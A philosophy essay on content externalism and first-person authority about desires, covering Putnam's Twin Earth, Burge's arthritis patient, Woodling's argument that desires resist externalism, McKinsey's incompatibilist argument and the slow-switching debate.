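# Content externalism and whether people know what they want

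## What content externalism says, and what authority about a want is

Content externalism is the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s, and it is now more popular than internalism, which denies this dependence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. Externalism conflicts with the assumption, which philosophers usually trace to Descartes, that a person could have the same thoughts even if the world were nothing like she supposes.

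Content externalism seems to conflict with the ordinary assumption that people can say what they think or want without investigating anything outside themselves. Philosophers call knowledge gained this way armchair knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes the problem: if a person's surroundings help determine what her thought is about, and she can't learn about her surroundings from the armchair, it is unclear how she can learn from there what she is thinking. Compatibilists hold that externalism and armchair knowledge of one's own thoughts can both be true, and incompatibilists deny it. Their stock example is the thought that water is wet. Wants get much less attention, although people rely on each other's word about what they want in much of ordinary life, from restaurant orders to consent for surgery.

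### Attitude and content

When a woman wants a glass of water, her mental state has two parts. The attitude is wanting, and the content is that she drinks a glass of water. Either can change while the other stays the same. If she believes or fears that she will drink a glass of water, only the attitude has changed, and if she wants a beer instead, only the content has.

"Content" is a loose word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes, and is roughly a synonym of "meaning". A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and its truth conditions are the states of affairs that would make it true. A desire has satisfaction conditions, which are the states of affairs that would fulfil it. Any situation in which the woman drinks a glass of water would fulfil her desire.

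A want is satisfied, in this sense, when the person gets what she wanted, whether or not she feels satisfied. If her flatmate has filled the water bottle with vodka, she will wrongly think she has got what she wanted until she tastes it. If she drinks water and is still thirsty, she has nevertheless got what she wanted.

Someone who says "I want a glass of water" can be mistaken in two ways. She may be wrong about the attitude, for instance if she only has a habit of reaching for a glass after a run and doesn't really want to drink. Or she may be wrong about the content, which is what externalism is a thesis about.

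### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

The argument for content externalism began with the meaning of words. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, attacked two assumptions that he thought nobody had challenged. One is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. He argued that no notion of meaning could satisfy both.

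Twin Earth is an imaginary planet that is like Earth, down to its English speakers, except that its lakes and taps contain a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same thing there, and would correct themselves once they found out what the liquid was. In 1750, scientists on both planets were still about fifty years from discovering the difference. Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth at that time, has a counterpart on Twin Earth with exactly the same feelings and interior monologue. Even then, Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his twin's applied to XYZ. Since nothing in the two men's heads differs, what is in the head cannot by itself settle what the word applies to.

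Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, a much longer version of the paper, argues that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, rather than applying to both liquids until chemistry narrowed it. He bases this on how people explain such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that a thing counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, and as most of what people around her call water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she takes the explanation back. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of science. So an Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

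Putnam also gave an everyday example. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" was true only of elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labor. A man who cares whether his wedding ring is gold needs the word "gold", but he can leave the testing to somebody else.

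All of this concerns what words mean. Putnam even wrote that it would be absurd to think his own psychological state was at all different from his duplicate's. He meant psychological states in what he called the narrow sense, which do not require that anything other than the person exists. Jealousy as people ordinarily understand it is not narrow in this sense, because a man who is jealous of his neighbour must have a neighbour.

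Other philosophers, including Burge and Colin McGinn, extended the point from words to thoughts. Twin Oscar has never encountered water or talked about it, so it is hard to see how he could believe anything about it. Oscar believes that water is wet, while his twin has a different belief, about a liquid that English has no word for (it is usually called "twin water"). A well-known flaw in the example is that human bodies are mostly water, so the twins cannot be exact duplicates. Putnam's other cases, such as a planet where aluminum and molybdenum are swapped, do not have this problem.

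Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued about thoughts from the start, and his example doesn't depend on a hidden chemical difference. A man has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary thoughts about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor of this fear. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man, who didn't know this, drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

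Next, Burge keeps the man the same and changes the people around him. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, the same things happen in his body, he hears and utters the same sounds, and he has the same pains. But in this community, physicians, dictionary writers and informed laymen also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh, so he is using the word correctly by their standards.

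Burge concludes that this second man has no beliefs about arthritis. He knows no word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. His beliefs and fears are about some broader ailment. The two men are the same internally, but the contents of their attitudes differ, so the difference must come from their linguistic communities.

Burge later made similar cases for water and sofas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* traces their common structure to the fact that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. So we can always imagine surroundings in which the person's mistaken beliefs would have been true beliefs about some other kind of thing.

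Gabriel Segal has objected that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh does not have the concept of arthritis, but has a concept of his own and uses the wrong word for it. I think most externalists would answer that the patient's conduct counts against this. If he had meant something private by "arthritis", the doctor's remark would not have contradicted him, and he would have had no belief to give up.

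He gave up the belief because he used the word to mean what doctors mean by it. Philosophers call this deference, which is using a word or concept with the meaning that one's community or its experts give it. Segal could reply that the patient was only correcting his vocabulary, and the example alone does not rule that out.

The point also holds for real communities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Peter Ludlow, in which the plant Americans call "chicory" is called "endive" in Britain, and vice versa. An American and a Briton who cannot tell the two salad greens apart might be internally alike in every relevant respect, yet be thinking of different plants when each says that chicory is delicious.

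Narrow content is content that depends only on a thinker's internal make-up, so any exact duplicate of her would share it, whatever the duplicate's surroundings. Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Segal hold that ordinary content is narrow, while Jerry Fodor and David Chalmers defend narrow content as a further kind alongside broad content, which depends on surroundings. If wants had narrow contents, the puzzle about armchair knowledge would presumably not arise for those contents. But Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in a book that every version of the idea is either false or of no interest. *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2021) examines their book.

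*Must Psychology Be Individualistic* presents Burge's conclusion as covering attitudes in general, including desires. One could doubt that desires are like beliefs in this respect. If they are, then when Oscar and his twin are both thirsty, Oscar wants water and his twin wants something else.

### Four claims about authority

First-person authority is the special standing people normally give to a person's own word about her mental states. "I'm the authority on what I want" can express at least four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

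The strongest claim is infallibility, that a person cannot be mistaken about what she wants. Few if any philosophers now hold this about all mental states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a counterexample. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him because she has faith in his insight. In fact she trusts her mother, so she is mistaken about her own mind. A therapist could just as easily persuade her, wrongly, that she wants to leave her job. Kate is mistaken about her attitude, though, not about who her mother is.

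Descartes made a more limited claim. He thought that a person could avoid error about her sensations and appetites if she took great care to judge no more than she was inwardly aware of, but that this care was very hard to keep up. Crispin Wright objects even to limited claims of this kind, because he thinks that applying a concept involves the possibility of getting it wrong, so there is no real knowledge where error is impossible.

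Privileged access is weaker and more plausible. A person has it if she is better placed than anyone else to know her own mental states. She can have it and still be wrong quite often, provided that others would be wrong more often. Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), makes a slightly different comparison. He says a person's beliefs about her own mental states are by and large more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. Both comparisons usually favour her, but only the first, between her and other people, bears on whether somebody else might know her wants better than she does.

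A person has peculiar access to her wants if she can find out what they are by a method that nobody else can use to find out what she wants. To learn that her husband wants a beer, she has to go by what he says and does. She does not seem to need that sort of evidence to learn what she wants herself.

Byrne points out that privileged access and peculiar access do not entail each other. Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about anyone's, by observing behaviour, except that they are always present to observe their own. On this view, people have privileged access without peculiar access. A woman might instead have peculiar access without privileged access, if her private sense of her own moods is so unreliable that her husband judges them better by looking at her face. Byrne does think the two are connected, since peculiar access presumably explains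 why people have privileged access. If that is the whole explanation, anything that destroys peculiar access threatens privileged access too. If always being present to observe themselves also gives people an advantage, some privileged access would remain.

Authority can also mean a default right to be believed, which concerns how other people should treat what a person says. Winokur (2021) defines authority along these lines, as the special credence that others owe, and tend to give, to a person's reports of her current mental states. A waiter who answers "I'd like the soup" with "no, you wouldn't" misunderstands how taking orders works, however well he knows the customer. On one view, which some philosophers attribute to Wittgenstein, the authority of such reports comes from this social practice and not from the speaker's superior knowledge. The right can lapse, for instance when there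 is good evidence that the speaker is lying.

Discussions of externalism often fail to distinguish knowledge from authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* credit Macdonald with separating two questions: how armchair knowledge of content is possible if externalism is true, and how such knowledge comes to be authoritative. If the right to be believed has a different source, answering the first question may not answer the second, though writers sometimes assume it does.

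### Which claim externalism threatens

Philosophers had challenged infallibility long before Twin Earth. Externalism raises a new problem for peculiar access, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Byrne's later work. Suppose that what Oscar wants depends on which liquid fills the lakes around him. To find out what he wants, he might then have to examine the liquid, which anybody can do, so he would no longer have a special method of knowing his own wants.

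Oscar might still be better placed than other people, because he is there for everything he says and does, including what he mutters to himself. So privileged access could survive the loss, though nothing guarantees it. A traveller who had analysed the liquids on both planets would know something relevant to Oscar's want that Oscar could not have learned in 1750.

Most philosophers on both sides reject the crudest argument that he has to examine the liquid, which is that surroundings fix content, so nobody can know the content without knowing the surroundings. People can know something without knowing the conditions that make their knowledge possible. A child can know that there is a cup in front of her without knowing anything about retinas. Incompatibilists have two main arguments besides this one. The first is based on slow switching, in which a person is moved to a lookalike environment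 without noticing and stays long enough for their concepts to take their content from it. The second comes from Michael McKinsey.

McKinsey published his argument in 1991 and defended it again in *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access*. It concerns three claims. The first is that Oscar can know from the armchair, without looking, that he is thinking that water is wet. The second is that if externalism is true, his having that thought requires some fact about his surroundings, which McKinsey calls E and which is simplified here to the fact that water exists. The third is that nobody can know E from the armchair. *The problem of armchair knowledge* (2003) sets out how these claims conflict. Oscar also knows, by philosophical reflection, that having the thought requires E, so he can deduce from the armchair that water exists, which is absurd. McKinsey concludes that externalism is inconsistent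 with "privileged access", but in Byrne's terms his target is peculiar access, because the absurdity comes from a way of knowing that involves no investigation. Noordhof, in *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown argument?*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which externalists must give up privileged access to their own minds or accept privileged access to the world. The argument works the same way if Oscar starts from "I want water", so long as externalism holds for wants.

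There are five main replies. Some philosophers deny that Oscar can know from the armchair that his thought requires E, since the Twin Earth story shows only that dealings with water are enough for thoughts about water, not that they are necessary. Others argue that externalism allows concepts that refer to nothing, so having a concept of something does not guarantee that it exists. Martin Davies and Wright accept Oscar's premises but deny that he could learn E from them, because anyone who grants those premises has already taken E for granted. Some incompatibilists keep externalism and give up armchair knowledge of content. The fifth reply accepts the conclusion that people know some facts about their surroundings from the armchair, though it is hard to find an externalist who clearly embraces this as an answer to scepticism about the external world.

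Denying that Oscar can know the requirement from the armchair seems to me the most promising reply for compatibilists, in at least one respect, because incompatibilists have had to keep revising E to answer it.

They weakened E to "either water exists or a community with the concept of water does", but Burge had already described a counterexample, a solitary theorist on a waterless planet who arrives at the concept by hypothesizing the H2O molecule. They then restricted the argument to people with no views about chemistry, which led to a dispute over whether such a person, living alone, would have no concept or only a vague one. Until that dispute is settled, McKinsey's argument does not show that anyone lacks peculiar access. If Oscar gave up armchair knowledge, he would lose peculiar access, but he could still keep a privileged position on Ryle's terms, since nobody else observes so much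 of him.

Suppose that a person's surroundings partly determine what her desires are about, and that she sincerely says, "I want water." Which of these claims is then false: that she cannot be mistaken about what she wants, that she is better placed than anyone else to know it, that she has a way of knowing it that nobody else can use, or that other people should take her word for it unless they have reason not to?

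## Whether surroundings fix the content of desires as they do that of beliefs

Putnam's and Burge's examples are mostly about what people believe. Oscar believes that water is wet, and the arthritis patient believes that his disease has spread to his thigh. Philosophers disagree about whether the examples would still support externalism if the two men wanted something instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* counts desires, along with beliefs and intentions, among the states whose dependence on surroundings is in dispute. Woodling (2016), in *Externalist Thought Experiments and Directions of Fit*, argues that the examples support internalism when they are about desires.

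### Direction of fit

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world. If a woman believes there is milk in the fridge and there isn't any, she should change her belief. With a desire, the world has to change to match the desire. If she wants there to be milk in the fridge and there isn't any, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she may go out and buy some.

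Philosophers usually credit the distinction to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), though J. L. Austin had drawn it four years earlier. John Searle explains it by asking who or what is responsible for a mismatch. On his view, as Kissine reports it, a person is responsible when her belief fails to fit the world, but when her desire goes unmet, the world is responsible, at least from her point of view.

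But direction of fit belongs to the attitude, and it isn't obvious why it should affect content. Jackson's *Narrow Content and Representation* describes the content of beliefs and desires in the same way. A belief represents how a person takes things to be, a desire represents how she would like them to be, and the content of each is the set of possibilities consistent with what it represents.

Woodling's explanation is that when philosophers judge examples about beliefs, they are tempted to look first at how the world is and only then at how the person thinks of it. When the examples are about desires, he says, they start with how the person thinks of what she wants. He believes that judgments about content go wrong whenever they neglect the person's own perspective and interests, and that desires make this error easier to see.

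### The traveller's bottle and the patient's thigh

For most of the paper Woodling grants what externalists say about beliefs. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The content of a desire depends on its satisfaction conditions, just as the content of a belief depends on its truth conditions.
2. The classic examples support externalism about thoughts in general only if people's verdicts on them hold for desires as well as beliefs.
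3. If we retell the examples with desires, the verdict is that the same things would fulfil the desires of people who are alike inside, whatever their surroundings.
4. So the classic examples do not, on their own, support externalism about thoughts in general.

Externalists can hardly object to the first premise, since they rely on it when they argue that Oscar and his twin have different beliefs because different facts would make those beliefs true. The second premise reflects how externalists came to their view. Woodling quotes Paul Boghossian's remark that externalists do not find externalism self-evident, but that their intuitions about Twin Earth seem to leave them little choice. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise, which Woodling supports with two cases.

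In one thought experiment, a man carrying a bottle of water is moved, without his knowledge, from Earth to Twin Earth. He lives there long enough for his word "water", and the concept he expresses with it, to apply to XYZ. One day he says "I want a drink of water" and drinks from the old bottle, which still contains H2O. He is no longer thirsty, and he thinks he has got what he wanted. But if his concept now applies only to XYZ, externalists seem committed to saying that he hasn't. To fulfil his desire, he would have to drink a glass of XYZ, which he can't tell apart from what he has just drunk. Woodling finds this absurd, because the H2O in the bottle would have fulfilled his desire for water on Earth.

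The verdict depends on a particular view of what a switch does to a person's concepts. Some externalists think the traveller would keep his old concept alongside the new one, so they could say he was using the old one when he wanted a drink from the old bottle. Woodling replies that we would then need much more context to work out which concept someone is using, whereas in the classic story the content of Oscar's belief follows directly from the meaning of "water".

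That seems hasty, because Oscar has spent his whole life around H2O and has no second concept he could be using. The classic story therefore supplies all the context it needs. Still, keeping both concepts does not help much if the traveller was thinking of the kitchen tap when he felt thirsty and noticed the bottle only afterwards.

In Woodling's other case, Burge's patient says, "I want the arthritis in my thigh to go away." His counterpart says the same thing in the community where "arthritis" also covers ailments of the muscles. Both men's pain then stops. On the externalist reading, the counterpart has got what he wanted, but Burge's patient hasn't and never could have, because arthritis occurs only in joints and there was none in his thigh to go away.

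Woodling accepts that people sometimes want things that cannot happen. A child may want Santa to bring her a pony, and an adult may want a soulmate too perfect to exist. But the patient's desire is about a real pain in his leg, and that pain can stop. Woodling concludes that both men want the same thing, which is for the pain that feels to them like arthritis to go away.

This second case is weaker than the first. Burge credits the patient with a belief that could not be true, that he has arthritis in his thigh, and Woodling does not dispute this when he argues about desires. If we can credit the patient with that belief, then the fact that a desire could not be satisfied is not by itself a reason to deny that he has it.

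An externalist could also deny that the patient's desire is frustrated. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley hold that every desire is conditional, and that when its condition fails, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw 2020) criticizes their view and discusses the example of Tom, who wants to eat, loses his appetite, and goes to bed without dinner. McDaniel and Bradley think it plainly wrong to call Tom's earlier desire frustrated. The patient's desire is presumably conditional on there being arthritis in his thigh, so "cancelled" seems a fair description of what happens to it when the doctor tells him that there never was any there.

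### Feeling satisfied and getting what one wanted

Shaw thinks we don't need such a complicated theory to explain Tom's case, because the puzzle comes from confusing different senses of "satisfied". The same might be true of the traveller's case.

The woman who drank water and was still thirsty got what she wanted without feeling satisfied. There are even desires whose fulfilment nobody could expect to feel. Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, describe a person who works to make their name live on after death, knowing they will not be there to enjoy it. People can also feel satisfied without getting what they want. In Farokhi Kakesh's *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (2023), someone who wants chocolate cake eats a fake while blindfolded and feels satisfied because it tastes and smells right, even though she hasn't eaten chocolate cake.

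The fake cake case is similar enough to the bottle case to give externalists an objection. If a convincing imitation of chocolate cake does not fulfil a desire for chocolate cake, they can ask why a convincing imitation of XYZ should fulfil a desire for XYZ.

Woodling anticipates this objection and answers it with a test. Suppose a man sets out to buy his wife a diamond necklace, and a dishonest jeweller sells him one made of cubic zirconia. He believes he got what he wanted, but when he learns what the stones are, he returns the necklace, because it mattered to him that they be diamonds. Woodling expects that the traveller, if told everything about H2O and XYZ, would still say he got the drink he wanted. So the traveller's desire really was fulfilled, and not just because he believed it was, since learning the facts could have changed his mind but didn't.

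Shaw describes another sense of "satisfied" that poses a problem for this answer. In one ordinary sense, an appetite such as hunger or thirst is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, through eating or drinking. A pill that erased a person's hunger would end it without satisfying it. Something can also end a desire without being what the desire was for. Wittgenstein made this point against Bertrand Russell: if I want an apple and lose my appetite because somebody punches me in the stomach, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch.

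The traveller's thirst ends in the normal way whether he drinks H2O or XYZ. So people who agree with Woodling that the bottle satisfied him may be thinking about his thirst rather than the content of his desire. Woodling could reply with another of Shaw's claims, that when a desire ends in the normal way, its content has plausibly come true as well. To resist this, an externalist would have to say that the traveller's thirst is distinct from his desire for what he calls "water".

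### One desire or two

Some externalists might reply that each man has two desires. The traveller wants to quench his thirst, which the bottle does, and he also wants what he calls "water", which he doesn't get. The patient wants the pain to stop and also wants the arthritis to stop. Woodling calls this the Kripkean strategy, after Saul Kripke's claim that people who think they have imagined water being XYZ have really imagined some other, water-like liquid being XYZ.

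Woodling objects that it is too rigid to insist that anyone who says "water" is thinking of a natural kind, with a hidden structure that fixes what belongs to it. People sometimes think of water that way, but at other times they are thinking only of a clear, colourless liquid with almost no smell or taste. It depends on what interests them, and someone who is thirsty, for example, is not interested in microstructure. Farkas (2003) makes a related complaint against externalists in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* She thinks that Twin Earth arguments fail because they do not properly account for the fact that only some features of the things around us matter to how we classify them.

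Recent work on ordinary reports of desires gives Woodling some support. In Fara's *Specifying Desires* (2012), Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow would not fulfil her desire, because she wants one that she can eat. In Grant and Phillips-Brown's example, Millie is eating a cookie and wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the fridge has gone off and she has no inclination to drink it. In both cases the report of the desire is true, but we cannot tell from its wording exactly what would fulfil the desire. It is therefore a mistake, even without Twin Earth, to infer the content of a desire directly from the word "water".

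But these examples show only that a desire can be narrower than the words used to express it. Only a fish would satisfy Fiona, though many fish wouldn't, and fresh milk is still milk. Woodling needs the traveller's desire to be *broader* than his words. On Twin Earth the traveller's word "water" applies only to XYZ, but Woodling says that H2O, which is not XYZ, fulfils his desire.

The two-desires reply also looks more natural in everyday cases. Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, whose neighbour has installed a full-size replica of Michelangelo's *David* in view of her kitchen window. She wants somebody to plant a tree in her yard by tonight to block it. Suppose, to extend their example, that the neighbour takes the statue down this afternoon. Trina now has the view she wanted, but no tree. Nobody would say that her desire for a tree had been fulfilled, only that she no longer had much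 reason for it. Perhaps the traveller, too, wanted "water" only to quench his thirst, and stopped wanting it once the thirst was gone.

If the traveller hears the full story and says "that's fine, it was what I wanted", he might be right about what he wanted or he might be settling for something else, and Woodling's test cannot show which. Farokhi Kakesh discusses a similar case, in which Jamie wants a particular Persian rug that he has seen online. His partner brings home one with a different pattern, and he is happy with it. On Farokhi Kakesh's account, Jamie's original desire was frustrated and he formed a new, less demanding one, which the rug satisfies. But Jamie may instead have been mistaken about his own desire and never wanted anything so specific.

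Behaviour does not settle the question either. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that people are disposed to do whatever they believe will satisfy their desires, so their dispositions are evidence of what would satisfy those desires. This works for Millie, who knows the milk is spoiled. But the traveller believes the bottle contains what he calls "water", so he would drink from it whether Woodling or the externalist is right about his desire. If we told him about the two liquids, he would probably drink either one when next thirsty, but by then he might want something different.

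The two-desires reply is at least consistent, and Woodling has not refuted it. Its drawback is that it credits the traveller with an unfulfilled desire whose fulfilment he will never miss. The drawback is smaller in the patient's case. Woodling says that the man, once corrected, would still believe that his desire for relief from the "arthritis-like pain" was satisfied. Externalists agree, but their claim was about a different desire, his desire for the *arthritis* to go away.

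### Why belief and desire have to share a concept

An externalist might concede the cases and apply externalism only to beliefs and other states that are supposed to fit the world. Woodling's reply is probably the most important part of his paper, but it has consequences he doesn't draw.

Suppose that surroundings fix the content of the traveller's beliefs but not of his desires. He wants a drink of water, in his old Earth sense, believes that twin water will come out of the kitchen tap, and walks to the kitchen. His desire is for one liquid and his belief is about another, so together they don't explain why he goes. Likewise, the patient's desire to be rid of his arthritis and his belief that his doctor can rid him of it explain why he makes an appointment only if "arthritis" expresses the same concept in both. In general, a desire for something and a belief about how to get it produce an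 action only when they are about the same thing and the person thinks of it with the same concept in both.

But this argument works in both directions. If belief and desire must share their concepts, then anyone who has good reason to accept externalism about beliefs has good reason to accept it about desires too. For such a person, Woodling's point about action counts against his own verdict on the bottle. To defend that verdict, he has to say that externalism is also wrong about beliefs, and he does, writing that considering the desires helps to show that the original intuitions about beliefs were mistaken. He also reports a remark by Noam Chomsky about Twin Oscar coming to Earth and asking for what comes out of the faucet, which he calls "water". Chomsky suggests that Twin Oscar behaves rationally and keeps his old beliefs, which allowed for the stuff on Earth to be water all along.

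However, a belief and a desire can share a concept even if the desire is not about water. The traveller might want only to quench his thirst and believe that the liquid in the tap will quench it. The shared concept is then *quenching thirst*, and the belief can be about XYZ without leaving a gap in the explanation. Once he decides to fetch some, he also wants to drink that liquid, and this desire takes its concept of the liquid from his belief. So the requirement of a shared concept supports externalism about what people want as a means, but leaves open whether externalism holds for what they want for its own sake.

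In *Belief and Desire Under The Elms*, Preti (2000) starts from the broader worry that externalism itself seems to conflict with common-sense explanations of action in terms of belief and desire, since Oscar and his twin make the same movements despite wanting different liquids. She criticizes Fodor's attempt to limit this conflict, but thinks that externalism and ordinary explanation can be combined.

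Woodling briefly considers two further replies. One appeals to conceptual atomism, Fodor's view that concepts have no internal structure and get their content from causal relations to things in the environment. Woodling does not try to refute atomism, because he targets only the classic examples and people hold atomism for other reasons. The other reply is that his cases are too strange for intuitions about them to be reliable. He answers that an externalist who says this would have to say the same of the original examples. That is fair for stories about switching, but Oscar never moves and his case is simpler than the traveller's, so it would be better to test desires on people who, like him, stay in one place.

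### Wants for a kind and wants for an effect

In Woodling's diamond necklace example, the stones that jewellers on Twin Earth call "diamonds" are a different mineral, which nobody can yet tell from ours. Oscar wants to give his wife a diamond necklace, and it matters to him that the stones are real. His internally identical twin would express his own desire in the same words. The necklaces are then exchanged before either man gets to the shop.

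By Woodling's test, neither man gets what he wanted. If Oscar learned that his stones were a foreign mineral that only looked like diamond, he would take back his claim to have bought diamonds, just as he would if they were cubic zirconia. His twin would do the same if his necklace turned out to be made of Earth diamonds. So different things would fulfil the two men's desires, even though the men are alike inside. By Woodling's first premise, the desires therefore have different contents, as externalists claim.

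An internalist can still say that both men want the same thing under a general description, such as "whatever jewellers around here call diamond", and that only the stones that fit it differ. This is a version of narrow content, on which satisfaction conditions do not settle the content of a desire, at least for the twins.

The same is true of gold as of diamond. A man who wants a gold ring does not want a merely gold-coloured one, even if he could never tell them apart. But if he only wants something shiny for a costume, brass will do.

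The content of a desire to cure a named disease depends on how other speakers use the name, as in Burge's example, rather than on chemistry. If Burge's patient leaves his savings to research into a cure for arthritis, he wants the money to go towards curing the disease that doctors call by that name, whatever it turns out to be. His counterpart, whose will uses the same words, wants a cure for a broader group of ailments. A drug that cured every inflamed joint but did nothing for muscles would fully satisfy the patient's desire and only partly satisfy his counterpart's. Both men chose the word in order to leave the medical classification to the experts, so it would be odd to say, as Woodling does about the thigh, that the classification does not matter to them.

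The clearest case is a parent's desire for her own child. If a hospital accidentally gives a mother somebody else's baby, her desire to take home her own child is unfulfilled, even if she feels everything she expected to feel and never finds out. Her counterpart on Twin Earth wants a different baby, although nothing inside the two women distinguishes them. This shows less than the diamond example does, since many internalists could accept that "my child" picks out different children for different mothers. But it does show that what would fulfil a person's desire can depend on external facts that she has no way of noticing.

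Thirst is at the other extreme. If somebody brought XYZ to Earth and gave Oscar a glass of it, it would be pedantic to tell him that he had not had the drink he wanted. Woodling's verdict seems right here, or at least more natural than the alternative. He reaches the same verdict about a hiker who hopes there is some water in his backpack.

Externalism can still apply when someone wants an effect. A person who wants to lower her cholesterol relies on her doctor for what cholesterol is and whether it has gone down. Facts about metals and how doctors use their terms help to settle what would fulfil her desire if she would let something other than her own experience decide whether she had got what she wanted, as with gold, arthritis or cholesterol. They have little or no role when she would go by her experience alone, as with thirst or a pain in the leg.

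On this view, a person's interests determine whether her surroundings matter, and the surroundings then determine which kind of thing she wants. Woodling accepts the first claim, saying that a person's interest in the world, not her environment, determines whether she thinks of a kind or an appearance. But his description of the concept of water as a natural kind refers to the liquid "around here", so it is hard to see how he could avoid the second claim in cases where the kind matters.

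Externalism therefore survives for a large class of desires, though not for all of them. This is compatible with Woodling's stated conclusion, which is only that the classic thought experiments cannot establish externalism by themselves, not that it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many theories of content entail externalism, including those on which a concept gets its content from its causal relations to things in the environment. All of these theories have difficulties, but if one of them is true of a concept, it should apply whether the person uses that concept in believing or in wanting. Sanford Goldberg also argues for externalism from the way non-experts acquire knowledge from experts. Woodling (2017), in *Knowledge Transmission and the Internalism-Externalism Debate about Content*, replies that internalists can account for such cases at least as well.

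Woodling's own view is that surroundings help to fix what a person's words mean but not what she wants. If so, the traveller on Twin Earth still wants what he wanted at home but misdescribes it. When he says "I want a drink of water", his neighbours take him to be asking for XYZ, and he would be equally happy with the bottle.

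## The slow-switching argument and the replies to it

Woodling's traveller, who drank from his old bottle on Twin Earth, had been through a slow switch. Woodling asked what would fulfil the traveller's desire, but most philosophers who discuss slow switching ask whether someone in his position could know what he was thinking or wanting.

### Burge's story and Boghossian's

Burge introduced slow switching in 1988 as a difficulty that he thought externalists could meet. He imagined a person who unknowingly moves back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, staying long enough each time to acquire the local concepts. The person sometimes has a thought about water and sometimes the corresponding Twin Earth thought, but he cannot compare the two or say when one replaced the other. The course notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quote Burge's remark that things would not even "feel" different.

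New surroundings change a person's thoughts only if he stays long enough. Mulnix, in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, contrasts slow switching with quick switching, in which the person leaves before this happens. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, imagines waking up on Twin Earth, pointing at some XYZ and saying "That's water". At first this is false, because he is still thinking about H2O. After several years there, he can say the same thing and be right.

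Burge did not think any of this threatened people's knowledge of their own thoughts. A person can see there is water in a glass without being able to tell water from every possible imitation, and Burge saw no reason to hold her reports of what she is thinking to a higher standard. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, points out that Burge treated the switches as only a logical possibility.

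Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, agrees with Burge up to a point. He rejects a quick argument against externalism, according to which a person can know she is thinking about water only if she knows she isn't thinking about twin water, and she can't know that without investigating which liquid is around her. Boghossian replies that she has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, and a possibility isn't relevant just because it is conceivable. Someone can know by looking that she has a dime in her hand, even if she hasn't checked the neighbourhood for counterfeiters and couldn't tell a dime from every possible fake. Similarly, twin water isn't a relevant alternative in normal circumstances.

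But if there is a lot of counterfeit money in town, the possibility that her coin is fake becomes relevant, and she doesn't know that it is a dime until she can rule that out, even if she has never heard about the counterfeits. So Boghossian supposes that Twin Earth really exists and that somebody has been travelling between the planets without knowing it. This makes the twin thought a relevant alternative. To rule it out, the traveller would need evidence about his surroundings, which he doesn't have.

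Boghossian called his result a paradox rather than concluding that people don't know their own minds, because he thought that the idea of acting intentionally presupposes such knowledge. He admitted that he couldn't yet say how it was possible.

### Whether the old concept survives

Externalists mostly agree that the traveller ends up with a concept of the local liquid, but they disagree about what happens to his old one. He loses it on the replacement reading, while on the addition reading he keeps it and uses one word to express both concepts.

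Replacement is the default in the literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*. Boghossian adopts it for simplicity, although he finds addition more interesting. Gibbons argues for addition, on the grounds that it's easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a concept but hard to see how it could take one away.

If the traveller has both concepts, though, something must determine which one he is using when he asks for "water". Boghossian doubts that there is a simple answer. The planet the traveller is on can't settle it alone, because then a quick switch would be enough to change his thoughts. Nothing in his head can settle it either, because he puts both thoughts in the same words, they feel the same, and they have the same effects on his reasoning.

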